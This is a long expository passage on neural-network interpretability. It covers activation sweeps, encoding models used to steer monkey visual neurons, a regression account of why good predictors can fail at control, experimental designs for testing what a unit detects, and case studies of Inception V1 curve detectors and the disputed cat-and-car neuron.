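Geirhos and colleagues also compared runs from photographs with human scores. For each of 84 Inception V1 units from the 2023 study, they started runs from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction at every step. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and human accuracy. The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps. The distance between the run's path and a straight line had almost no correlation with human accuracy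 (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The angle may indicate which units are easier to understand, but these results don't show whether starting from a photograph makes the images more helpful.

A direct test would show one group images from a sweep within the natural range, another the usual maximal images, and a third photographs with the same activations as the sweep. Everyone would then judge new photographs that activate the unit at moderate levels, without seeing the examples that excite it least. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, the study would need about 1,500 independent answers per group. Answers from the same person or about the same unit usually aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

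## Sweeps tested on neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists can't compute the gradient of a neuron in a monkey's brain, so to make a sweep for one, they first fit an encoding model, which uses an artificial network to predict how fast the neuron fires when the monkey looks at a given picture. They optimise images until the model predicts the firing rates they want, then show those images to the monkey and record the neuron's response. Because the optimiser has access only to the model, the recording can show that the predictions were wrong for the whole sweep.

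Testing a sweep on a neuron adds a third number, the measured firing rate, to the requested and attained activations. Suppose the researcher requests 60 spikes per second, the model predicts 58 for the final image, and the neuron fires at 35. The gap between 60 and 58 comes from the optimisation, while the gap between 58 and 35 comes from errors in the model and noise in the recording. A sweep on an artificial unit has only the first gap.

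### Eleven firing rates

The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), by Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang, Thomas Fel and five colleagues, applies this test to sweeps. Hundreds of models predict neurons' responses to photographs about equally well, and the study examines whether they are equally good models of what the neurons respond to. Each sweep covers eleven firing rates, some within the neuron's normal range and some far beyond it.

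Wang described the design and first results in November 2025. By then the experiment covered five macaques, with electrodes in visual areas V3 and V4 or in the front part of inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later area where many neurons respond to objects and faces. It had four stages:

1. The researchers showed the monkeys about 1,000 photographs in quick succession and recorded the responses.
2. Overnight, they ran the photographs through ten pretrained networks and fitted each network's activations to the recorded firing rates. For each recording site, they used the layer that predicted held-back photographs best.
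3. For the most reliable sites, each model edited ten seed photographs towards the eleven targets.
4. In a second session, they showed the edited images to the monkeys and compared the responses with the predictions.

Using all ten models requires 1,100 images per site. The models included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. Some were robust versions, trained to resist adversarial examples.

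The fitting method in stage 2 was ridge regression. It looks for the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (rᵢ − w·h(xᵢ))² + κ|w|²

Here rᵢ is the neuron's firing rate for photograph i, h(xᵢ) is the list of activations in the chosen layer, and κ sets a penalty on large weights. The prediction for a new image is w·h(x). The weights define a direction in that layer, and a researcher can sweep that direction like any other. The edits in stage 3 used the method from *Feature Accentuation*, with a target level instead of the maximum.

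Most of the networks, apart from AlexNet, predicted the neurons' responses to new photographs about equally well. But their edited images looked very different from one another, and the neurons responded to them very differently. Images from the robust ResNet and the robust vision transformer consistently raised and lowered the neurons' firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Wang describes these images as more "shape-like" and those from the other models as more "texture-like".

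In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (May 2026), Wang, Prince and colleagues also reported that models which failed to control neurons tended to add fine ripples to the images, and that these ripples had less effect on the neurons. Some of these models could still predict which images made by other models would work.

Models can have equal prediction scores without predicting well. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) estimates that artificial networks explain about half the variation in IT responses, and notes that scores have hardly changed in ten years. Networks that each explain half the variation can easily make different errors on the rest. They can also reach the same score for different reasons, which tests using only photographs may never reveal.

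### The two-network pilot

The earlier experiment by Prince and colleagues provides the clearest numbers. It compared two models that predicted firing about equally well but edited photographs differently. The model based on a robust ResNet-50 emphasised face contours, while the one based on a standard ResNet-50 emphasised textures. The two macaques had electrodes in parts of IT that respond to faces. The researchers fitted both models to responses to 800 photographs, chose the five most reliable sites in each animal, and tested 220 edited images at each site. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that the same monkey saw the edited images the next day under identical recording conditions.

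To score control, they correlated the intended levels with the recorded responses and averaged over the seed photographs. The table gives the mean over five sites, with the standard deviation across sites:

| Animal | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 ± 0.116 | 0.855 ± 0.055 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 ± 0.189 | 0.711 ± 0.123 |

The gap in control is large compared with the spread between sites, and it appeared in both animals. But Prince and colleagues tested only ten sites, which they selected for reliability, so the gap might be smaller at noisier sites.

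Correlation also doesn't measure how much a neuron's response changes over a sweep. If the targets run from 0 to 10 in steps of 1 and the response rises by only 0.1 per step, the correlation without noise is a perfect 1, although the neuron ends at 1 instead of 10. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the recorded responses lowers the correlation to about 0.53. With the same noise, a neuron that follows the targets fully has a correlation of about 0.99. A low score can therefore mean that the images push the neuron in the right direction but too weakly, or that they push it in the wrong direction from some seeds. Plotting the recorded response against the requested one, with a separate line for each seed, would show which happened.

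Bolder edits alone would not easily explain the robust model's better results. A neuron may fire more in response to almost any conspicuous change, but the sweeps also included images that should have reduced firing, and a graded response in both directions is harder to get by accident. The comparison is also fairly well controlled, since both models started from the same photographs and used the same editing method.

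Better evidence comes from images optimised to make one model predict strong firing and the other predict suppression. In *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, Wang (2025) reports that the neurons' firing fell in response to images that raised the standard model's prediction and lowered the robust model's, and rose in response to images that did the opposite. Both models seem to share the features that matter for ordinary photographs, and Wang concludes that the predictive features found only in the standard model are more likely to be spurious.

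These results show that the robust model's images drive the neurons more accurately, but not that "face contours" correctly describes what the neurons respond to. Prince and colleagues came up with that description by looking at the images, and the experiment on the monkeys' neurons tested only the images.

### Why good predictors can fail at control

Wang and colleagues explain the gap with a simple linear model. As an invented example, suppose images have just two features, where x₁ is the amount of some broad shape and x₂ is the amount of fine ripple. Across photographs, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ has one of only 0.01, because photographs contain little fine ripple. The neuron responds to the shape and ignores the ripple, so its true weights are (1, 0). Each recorded response also includes noise with a standard deviation of 1.

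In ordinary regression without a ridge penalty, the typical error in a weight is

noise / (√n × standard deviation of the feature)

where n is the number of photographs. With 800 photographs, this is 0.035 for the shape and 3.5 for the ripple. A fitted model with weights of (1, 3) would therefore be unremarkable. Its prediction for a typical photograph is off by only about 0.03, and its correlation with the neuron's noise-free response is above 0.999. No test on photographs of this kind would reveal the mistake.

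Now the researcher asks for an image that raises the prediction by 10. The smallest change that does so goes along the weights themselves:

Δx = 10w / |w|² = 10 × (1, 3) / 10 = (1, 3)

The predicted increase is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The real neuron responds only to the first feature, so its firing rises by 1. The image also contains 300 times as much ripple as a typical photograph.

Call this Model B, and compare it with Model A, which has the correct weights:

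| Change to the image | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | Neuron's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made with Model A: (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Made with Model B: (1, 3) | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Model B's own image fails to control the neuron, but Model B correctly predicts whether Model A's image, which has no added ripple, will work. This matches the finding that some models whose own images controlled neurons poorly could still predict which of the other models' images would work.

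Halving the typical error takes four times as many photographs. A ridge penalty also reduces the error, and in this example even a small one would nearly remove the ripple weight. But real layers have thousands of features, and researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on photographs, even though those predictions hardly depend on such errors. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to predict which weights are most prone to error for a given number of photographs, number of features and noise level. They suggest keeping the edits closer to natural images.

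The theory covers the fit between a network and a neuron, but it does not explain why networks trained to resist adversarial examples do better at control. One plausible reason is that such training makes a network less sensitive to fine patterns, so fewer of them can distort the regression. Mineault describes some evidence for this from Muzellec and Kar (2026), who tried to predict artificial units from brain recordings. This was harder than predicting neurons from artificial units, which suggests that the networks contain many features the brain lacks. Units in adversarially trained networks were easier to predict this way.

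*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reached a similar result by making small targeted changes to images. Sensitivity to these changes distinguished the candidate brain models better than prediction accuracy alone. The changes from robust models transferred to other architectures and altered the images in meaningful ways, while those from standard models did not transfer. But robustness doesn't make a network humanlike in every respect, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

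### Other experiments that steered the brain with images

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo ran an influential early experiment of this kind at MIT in 2019. They used a network to synthesise images that would make neurons in area V4 of monkeys fire as strongly as possible, and MIT News reported that these images produced about 40% more activity than natural images. The result showed that an encoding model could be useful outside the range of its training data. But an experiment that aims only for the highest response tests just one end of a sweep. The model could correctly predict which images produce the strongest firing and still be wrong about which produce moderate firing, or about how much a given change to an image should increase firing.

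Gaziv and colleagues made much smaller changes to natural images in their 2025 study of monkey IT. They aimed to change the activity of chosen sites without affecting nearby ones. The recorded changes agreed quantitatively with the model's predictions and were concentrated at the chosen sites. The researchers could also impose a chosen pattern of activity on a whole group of sites. Their experiment tests specificity, which a sweep of one neuron doesn't, because a series of images could raise that neuron's firing in eleven clear steps while raising the firing of all its neighbours just as much.

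*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, used the neuron's own firing rate to guide the search instead of an encoding model. The researchers recorded from areas V1, V4 and posterior IT, starting with two macaques and later adding two more. In each session they chose one unit and ran two searches side by side, one with the image generator BigGAN, which mostly makes pictures of objects, and the other with the generator DeePSim, which is better at textures.

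Each image appeared once for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond gap. Its score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. After each block, an optimiser used the scores to propose new images. Because conditions can change during a run, the researchers mixed images from both searches at random. A drowsy monkey or a deteriorating signal would then affect both searches about equally, which makes this a sound way to compare branches on a neuron.

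However, this design loses the independent check. The optimiser uses the neuron's firing rate at every stage, so a high final rate shows that the search worked but is little evidence that anyone understood the neuron beforehand. The experiment can test how well each kind of image suits the neuron by comparing the progress of the two searches. The results also depend on which images the generators can produce. Prince and colleagues avoided generators so that the edits would reflect only the encoding model.

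*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) shows how to add a control. For each neuron, the researchers used a model to find the most exciting image and a set of different images that should excite the neuron almost as much. The neuron might respond strongly to the set simply because those images were close to the best one, so the researchers also made control images by changing the best image in random directions. They kept every control closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than any image in the set.

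The controls evoked on average only 55% of the response to the model's images, so closeness alone does not explain the result. The difference was less clear for single neurons, reaching significance in only 36.8% of them, and in 20.8% after correcting for the large number of tests. Sweeps could use the same kind of control. For every edited image, the researcher would add one that changes the seed by the same amount in a random direction, and check that the neuron's firing doesn't also follow the targets on these random edits.

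The experiments in people use fMRI, which measures the combined activity of many neurons, so they target whole regions. BrainDiVE generates images with a diffusion model steered by the gradients of an fMRI encoding model. According to the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, researchers showed these images to 12 participants in 2026. The images activated the intended regions and produced significantly stronger category selectivity than natural images did. The encoding model had not been trained on data from any of these participants, so the experiment tested whether its predictions about a region hold for other people's brains.

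Not all images optimised for the brain are tested this way. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* compared its images with what neuroscientists already knew about each region. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) synthesised images for three human visual areas. It had to fix their average brightness and contrast, because the best image was otherwise blank. The predicted responses were 6.5, 9.6 and 10.3 standard deviations above the average for photographs, while the best photograph reached about 2.5. The paper treats these images as showing the direction that increases the model's predicted response, since no recording confirms that the brain would respond so strongly.

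### Independent checks inside an artificial network

The Kempner study used the same eleven targets for every model. Judged only by their own predictions, the standard and robust networks could both have produced flawless sweeps. The researchers found a difference between them when they measured something that the optimisation had not used.

For a unit in an artificial network, the optimiser reads the activation directly. If a run for the wheel channel attains 6, the channel's activation on that image is 6, and recording it again adds nothing. This has the advantage that there is no encoding model that could be wrong, but it also means that eleven dots on the diagonal line show only that the optimiser works. They do not test the researcher's interpretation, such as the claim that the channel responds to plates when moderately active and to wheels when highly active. To test that claim, the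 researcher has to derive a prediction from it about something the run did not optimise.

One option is to train the small classifier again from different random weights, find the wheel channel's closest counterpart, and give the second network the images from the first sweep. If the counterpart's activation rises steadily along the series, the images contain something that both networks use. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) makes a related comparison between models of the human visual cortex. It constrains several models in a family at once and tests whether image changes that preserve their predicted responses also preserve those of other families.

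The test should run in both directions. In the invented example, Models A and B agree about A's image and disagree only about B's, so someone who tried only A's image on both models would conclude that they were equivalent. Even a test in both directions can't show which model is right about the neuron. If the neuron's true weights were (1, 3), its response to both images would be 10 and Model A would be the wrong one, but the predictions in the table would be the same.

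A failed transfer between artificial units needs a different interpretation. If an image excites the wheel channel in one network but not its counterpart in another, the pattern may be a quirk of the first network. The failure is evidence against a claim about classifiers in general, but not against a claim about this one channel, which still responds to the image. A successful transfer is also weaker evidence than a neuron's response. Mineault discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large, diverse datasets tend to converge on the same representations. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may also share shortcuts, such as relying on grass to recognise cows.

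New natural images give a more direct test of how the channel behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a sweep shows plates at an activation of 2 and wheels at 6. Before looking at any more activations, the researcher can collect 100 photographs of plates and 100 of wheels, none used in the sweep, and predict that the wheels will excite the channel more. If the average activations are 0.4 for plates and 0.5 for wheels, the sweep has found images that can drive the channel, but photographs of plates and wheels hardly excite it. The prediction could have failed, as the standard ResNet's predictions did in the monkeys.

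Ordinary photographs never push the wheel channel above 6, so they cannot test the sweep's images for 12 and 40. In the monkey experiments, researchers could test targets beyond the natural range by showing the monkeys the synthetic images and recording the neurons' responses. For an artificial unit, the researcher has to make new images for those levels by some other method, such as drawing a plain wheel with very high contrast, and predict the activation before measuring it.

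## Testing a claim about what a unit detects

A prediction about new photographs can fail, but a successful one may still be weak evidence. If photographs of wheels excite the wheel channel more than photographs of plates do, the channel may be responding to spokes, tyres or any fine detail inside a circle. The researcher needs a test whose expected result differs between these explanations.

Suppose a unit seems equally likely at first to detect spokes or fine detail. If a spoke detector would produce the observed result 90% of the time and a fine-detail detector would produce it 80% of the time, the result raises the probability that the unit detects spokes from 50% to only 53%. If a fine-detail detector would produce it 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%.

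### A procedure

For the claim that spokes excite the wheel channel, the test could go as follows:

1. State the claim, including the kind of image and the range of activations. For example, adding spokes to a round object raises the channel's activation from about 2 to about 6.
2. Derive a prediction that could fail. If runs start from a plain disc, the image for a target of 6 will have more lines radiating from the centre than the image for 2.
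3. Name the rival explanation. If the channel responds to any fine detail inside a circle, the disc could just as well gain numerals, petals or cracks.
4. Choose targets and seeds that separate the two. Ten photographs of plain discs are suitable seeds. A bicycle wheel is not, because its spokes may survive whichever explanation is right.
5. Fix the scoring rule. Someone who doesn't know the targets looks at one pair of images per seed and picks the one with more radiating lines. The claim passes if that person picks the image for 6 at least nine times out of ten, which guessing would achieve about 1% of the time.
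6. Run controls, by repeating the sweep on random directions in the same layer and on the same channel of an untrained network.
7. Check natural images. Predict how strongly new photographs of spoked wheels, clocks and plain discs will excite the channel, then measure the activations.

The researcher should write down the first five steps before making any images. Otherwise it is tempting to count petals as spokes.

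For each random direction, the targets should sit at the same percentiles of its natural range as they do for the wheel channel. If the researcher scores 19 random directions in the same way, the wheel channel has a one in 20 chance of scoring highest by luck. This control matters because random directions can look meaningful too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, which found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

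The untrained network is a check on the method itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of spots it tested, and it found some in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, also give plausible explanations for networks with random weights. If the scorer finds spokes just as often in images from an untrained network, the spokes probably come from the regulariser or from the scorer's expectations.

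Controls can also test whether the content of an edit matters. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) replaced patches of images and measured whether a neuron's activation rose. Patches that matched the proposed concept raised it significantly more than non-matching patches, random patches, patches in shuffled positions or changes made elsewhere in the image. The equivalent test for the wheel channel would be to paste spokes, numerals and random texture in turn into the same disc.

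### Four kinds of claim

How much a sweep can do depends on the claim:

| Claim | What sweeps and branches can do | What else the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| More spokes raise the activation | Support it or refute it | New photographs |
| The channel responds only to wheels | Refute it, but never prove it | A large sample of photographs at every activation level |
| Two networks share this channel | Refute it, or give it some support | Images that separate similar features |
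| The network uses this channel to recognise cars | Very little | Interventions, such as switching the channel off |

The claim that the channel responds only to wheels covers every possible image, so one picture of a clock that reliably excites the channel refutes it, unless invisible noise in the picture causes the response. Even many pictures of wheels can't prove the claim, because another seed might have produced a clock.

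A sample of photographs can put an upper limit on how common exceptions are. If 300 random photographs that strongly excite the channel all contain wheels, exceptions probably make up less than 1% of such photographs. (If they made up 1%, a sample of 300 would miss them all only 5% of the time.) But the limit applies only to that collection and that range of activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a 2026 paper on a language model, describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for one strong activation in 200, a researcher who read 100 random examples would miss them all 61% of the time.

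It is hard to tell whether two networks share a unit because different features often occur together. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, whose activations could be highly correlated on photographs even though the detectors do quite different things. A researcher can try to distinguish such units with a run that optimises for a high activation from one and a low activation from the other. If the result is a furry cushion, photographs of cushions can confirm the difference. An invisible change to the seed means little, since small patterns of noise can probably separate almost any two units that are not identical. If runs from many seeds fail to separate the units, that is some support for the claim that the networks share a unit.

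Sweeps reveal very little about what the network does with a unit. The optimisation depends only on the layers up to the unit, so the researcher could fill every later layer with random numbers and get the same images. Meta AI (2020) compares this to studying a car's exhaust to learn how the car moves, since the exhaust is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the unit and measures the effect on the output. To test whether the small classifier uses the wheel channel to recognise cars, the researcher can fix the channel at its average activation and run photographs of cars through the network. If it does, the "car" score should fall, but less for cars with hidden wheels, and the "cat" score should hardly change. The researcher can also fix a random channel in the same way to see how much damage to expect from any such change.

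Published interventions have given mixed results. *What One Neuron Knows* reports that removing a single unit associated with trees from an image generator reduced the trees in its pictures by 53.3%. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from classifiers, one at a time and in groups, and found that the easily interpretable ones were no more important than the confusing ones. A unit can therefore be a good wheel detector without being essential. If switching it off has no effect, the network may not use it, or other units may carry the same information.

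### A strong case: curve detectors

Curve detectors are probably the best-understood neurons in Inception V1. *Curve Detectors*, from 2020, studies ten of them in layer mixed3b, and neuron 379 in particular. (Here, as in much of this literature, a "neuron" is a whole channel.) The article divides the claim that these neurons detect curves into four parts:

- Curves cause the activation, and not something that merely tends to accompany them.
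- The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- They have no meaningful second function.
- Together, they cover every orientation.

The images optimised to activate neuron 379 always showed curves, even when the researchers also optimised them to differ from one another. This is good evidence that curves cause the activation and some evidence against a second function. Photographs alone might have suggested a clock detector, because many of those that activated the neuron most were of clocks.

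To study neuron 379 below its maximum activation, Nick Cammarata, one of the article's authors, labelled more than 800 photographs without seeing their activations. The photographs came in equal numbers from successive bands of the neuron's activation range. He labelled each one "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" or "opposing curve", the last meaning a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels separated well by activation, with clear curves at the top and opposing curves at the bottom.

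Strong activations are rare, however. The neuron was active in just 11% of cases, usually weakly, and its positive activations roughly followed an exponential distribution. Most of the images that activated it at all were not clear curves. The article argues that a band of activations should count in proportion to its contribution to the average, which is the activation multiplied by how often it occurs:

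contribution of activation a = a · p(a)

If activations follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, a fraction e⁻ᵏ of them exceed kμ, and these account for a fraction (1 + k)e⁻ᵏ of the total activation. When k = 3, the strongest 5% of activations account for 20% of the total.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's activity. The article attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. Visualisations of what had excited the neuron give this some support, as they showed faint curves in many of the photographs labelled "unrelated". They are less convincing than the blind labels, because they were optimised images and the people looking at them expected curves. Of the four parts of the claim, the absence of a second function has the weakest support, and the article concludes only that any such function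 would have to be rare.

The researchers also drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and radius, and measured the activation for each. This is the reverse of a sweep, in which the researcher sets the activation and looks at the resulting image. Each neuron's response, plotted against orientation, forms a single bump around the angle that excites it most. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron, its activation gradually fell and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The best of the simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average on photographs.

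These plots give predictions for a sweep. Suppose the bump has the form

a(θ) = A · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

where θ₀ is the preferred orientation, A the highest activation and σ the width, say 20 degrees. The activation falls to half of A when the curve is about 24 degrees off. A run with a target of A/2 could therefore produce a good curve at the wrong angle. It could also produce a flatter or fainter curve at the right angle, so restarts and different seeds should give a mixture. A sweep that showed cups at A/2 would be a surprise.

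The main rival explanation was that the neurons respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. The researchers tested this with drawings of angles made from two straight lines. An angle excited a neuron most when it most closely matched the neuron's preferred curve, and each step in rounding the corner raised the highest activation. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if the neuron responds to them as very large curves.

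Very small changes to a drawing sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. So the neurons are less robust than the smooth bumps suggest, and a single image per target could be quite unrepresentative.

Olah and colleagues add three arguments that no sweep could supply, all based on the network's weights. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier curve detectors placed along its curve and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Later units that involve curves, such as circle and spiral detectors, use its output in the expected way. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

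They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, though they called their evidence for shared units anecdotal.

### Curve features that single neurons miss

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are spread unevenly around a circle. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart, but *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps in the orientations they cover. Some "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

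In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing orientations among directions instead of neurons. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the network's early layers and tested the resulting features with the same kind of artificial curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. The network therefore represents curves that a sweep over all ten neurons would not have found.

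Neuron 359, one of the double curve neurons, split mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, and the third was another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the number of active features. As the penalty increased, the double curve detector's highest activation fell and those of the two ordinary curve detectors rose.

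This fits the view that the neuron combines two separate features, but how cleanly the neuron splits depends on the penalty, which the researcher chooses. Optimising images from different seeds could help test this view. If neuron 359 responds to two separate curves, seeds that lean towards one curve should produce images with only that curve. If it responds to a single shape containing both, such as an S, most seeds should produce the whole shape.

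Gorton describes the results as examples, not a systematic survey. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch of the layer where curve detectors are concentrated, and later experiments showed that many features spread across several branches. More curve features may remain to be found.

Gorton also found that the Lucent library's copy of Inception V1 had small errors in a normalisation layer, and these errors significantly changed the network's behaviour. Anyone testing a claim about a neuron should first check that their copy of the network gives the same activations as the original.

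### A disputed case: the cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues concluded from its optimised images that the three have no subtle feature in common.

In October 2026, Cammarata withdrew this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 article and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to the new essay, the best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together "was misread". DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, explains that the neuron responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Cat faces and car fronts both have this shape, as do foxes' faces and some flames and jets of water. Soft, round shapes inhibit the neuron.

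Another Chinese report, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. According to the report, ordinary activation maximisation adds whiskers and fur to images for units that detect something else, because cats and dogs are so common in the training photographs. The team therefore adjusted the regulariser to keep each run close to the way activations rise on real photographs. They also looked at what the neuron responds to least, and found round faces, balls and wheels.

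Both changes are sensible. The 2020 reading relied heavily on maximal images, which can mislead, and a good description should account for low activations as well as high ones. But "V shape" is a loose description that somebody came up with after seeing the pictures. If an impartial person would find a V in 40% of random photographs, the probability of finding one in all nine of a neuron's top photographs by chance would be about 1 in 3,800. Someone looking for a V might find one in 90% of photographs, and would then find one in all nine 39% of the time. The description also has to account for the cat legs, and although two legs do roughly form a V, so do many other things.

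Cammarata has also revised the interpretation of the second famous example, in which a car detector in layer mixed4c passes its signal to a group of apparent dog detectors in the next layer. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in neurons that detect something else. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. In Cammarata's account, the team traced the signals and switched neurons off, and concluded that the supposed dog detectors respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. This is better evidence than looking at the images again, because it concerns how the network uses the neurons.

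### What the retrained networks add

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from newly trained networks. The original Inception V1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally interpretable. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars.

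This bears on the superposition hypothesis, because if a shortage of neurons were enough to make a network combine unrelated things, the smallest networks should do it most. However, the 300-fold range applies only to the improved architecture, and neuron 55 is in the original network. Cammarata acknowledges that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. Even the least legible neurons in those layers seemed to start responding to related things as training went on, which the essay calls recursive generalisation. These results make a shared feature more plausible for neuron 55, but they can't show that it exists or that it is a V.

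DeepTech also describes an extreme test in which Cammarata cut one layer of Inception V1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, replaced those that had detected curves at particular angles. That fits recursive generalisation, but it may not be strong evidence against superposition. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, features shared space when each was rare. Curves are common, so a layer with only ten neurons might dedicate neurons to them under either hypothesis.

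### A proposed test for the V shape

The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. It varies an object's shape separately from its identity, because a pointed cat face fits both readings.

The researcher first defines a V: two edges that meet at an angle of between 30 and 100 degrees and span at least half of the patch that the neuron covers. Several people who know nothing about the neuron then sort new photographs into four groups:

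1. cats and cars with a V-shaped outline
2. cats and cars with a rounded outline
3. other objects with a V shape, such as flames and folded paper
4. other objects with a rounded shape, such as balls and bowls

Let m₁ to m₄ be the neuron's average activations for the four groups. Three numbers summarise them:

shape effect = [(m₁ − m₂) + (m₃ − m₄)] / 2

object effect = [(m₁ − m₃) + (m₂ − m₄)] / 2

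interaction = (m₁ − m₂) − (m₃ − m₄)

The invented averages below show what different explanations predict:

| Explanation | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ | Shape effect | Object effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cat and car features | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| A shared V shape | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either a V or a cat or car is enough | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | −3.5 |
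| Only a V-shaped cat or car will do | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

The last two rows matter because both published readings could be wrong. The neuron could respond separately to cats, cars and V shapes. Photographs of flames that excite it would then seem to confirm that the shared V matters, even though a round-faced cat would excite it just as much. The researcher should also calculate the numbers for cats and cars separately, in case the V matters for only one of them.

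Photographs of this kind differ in many other ways, so the sweep starts from eight photographs in each group and changes them. Its targets are the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles of the neuron's activation before ReLU. With three restarts, this takes 576 runs, or nearly eight hours at 48 seconds each. Feature accentuation suits this test because its penalty keeps the images close to the starting photographs, and the dispute is partly about shortcuts in images that are far from them.

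The most informative seeds are rounded cats and V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. If the neuron detects a V shared by cats and cars, raising the target should make a round cat face more pointed without strengthening its whiskers, and should sharpen the fold in a photograph of folded paper without adding eyes or headlights. If the neuron has separate cat and car features, raising the target should strengthen the cat's whiskers and eyes while its outline stays round, and should add parts of cats or cars to the paper. Lowering the target should make a pointed cat face rounder if the neuron detects the shared V, or less like a cat if it has separate features.

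People who know neither the targets nor the two readings then rate every image from 0 to 10 for how pointed, how catlike and how carlike it is. Before the runs begin, the researcher decides how much each rating has to change between the 25th and 99th percentiles to count. If whiskers and points both become stronger in the runs from most seeds, the sweep has not separated the two readings, and the researcher has to use the photographs to choose between them.

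Artificial drawings are a further check, as they were for curves. The researcher draws two strokes, varies the angle between them from 20 to 180 degrees and gradually rounds the corner. Each drawing comes in plain, furry and metallic versions. A V detector should respond most at one particular angle in all three versions, and less as the corner becomes rounder.

The controls are 19 random directions in mixed4e, the same channel in an untrained copy of the network, and every other neuron in the layer. If sharp angles excite half the layer, the V shape is a poor description of what distinguishes neuron 55, even if it scores well. Even if the V description passes every test, we still won't know what the network uses the V for. Finding that out would require switching the neuron off and checking, for instance, whether the network becomes worse at recognising foxes.

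### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes the same argument for language models. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job, so the claim that a pole has only one job is approximate.

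The companion paper tests descriptions by what they predict. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. They then scored the descriptions in several ways:

- In the detection test, a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
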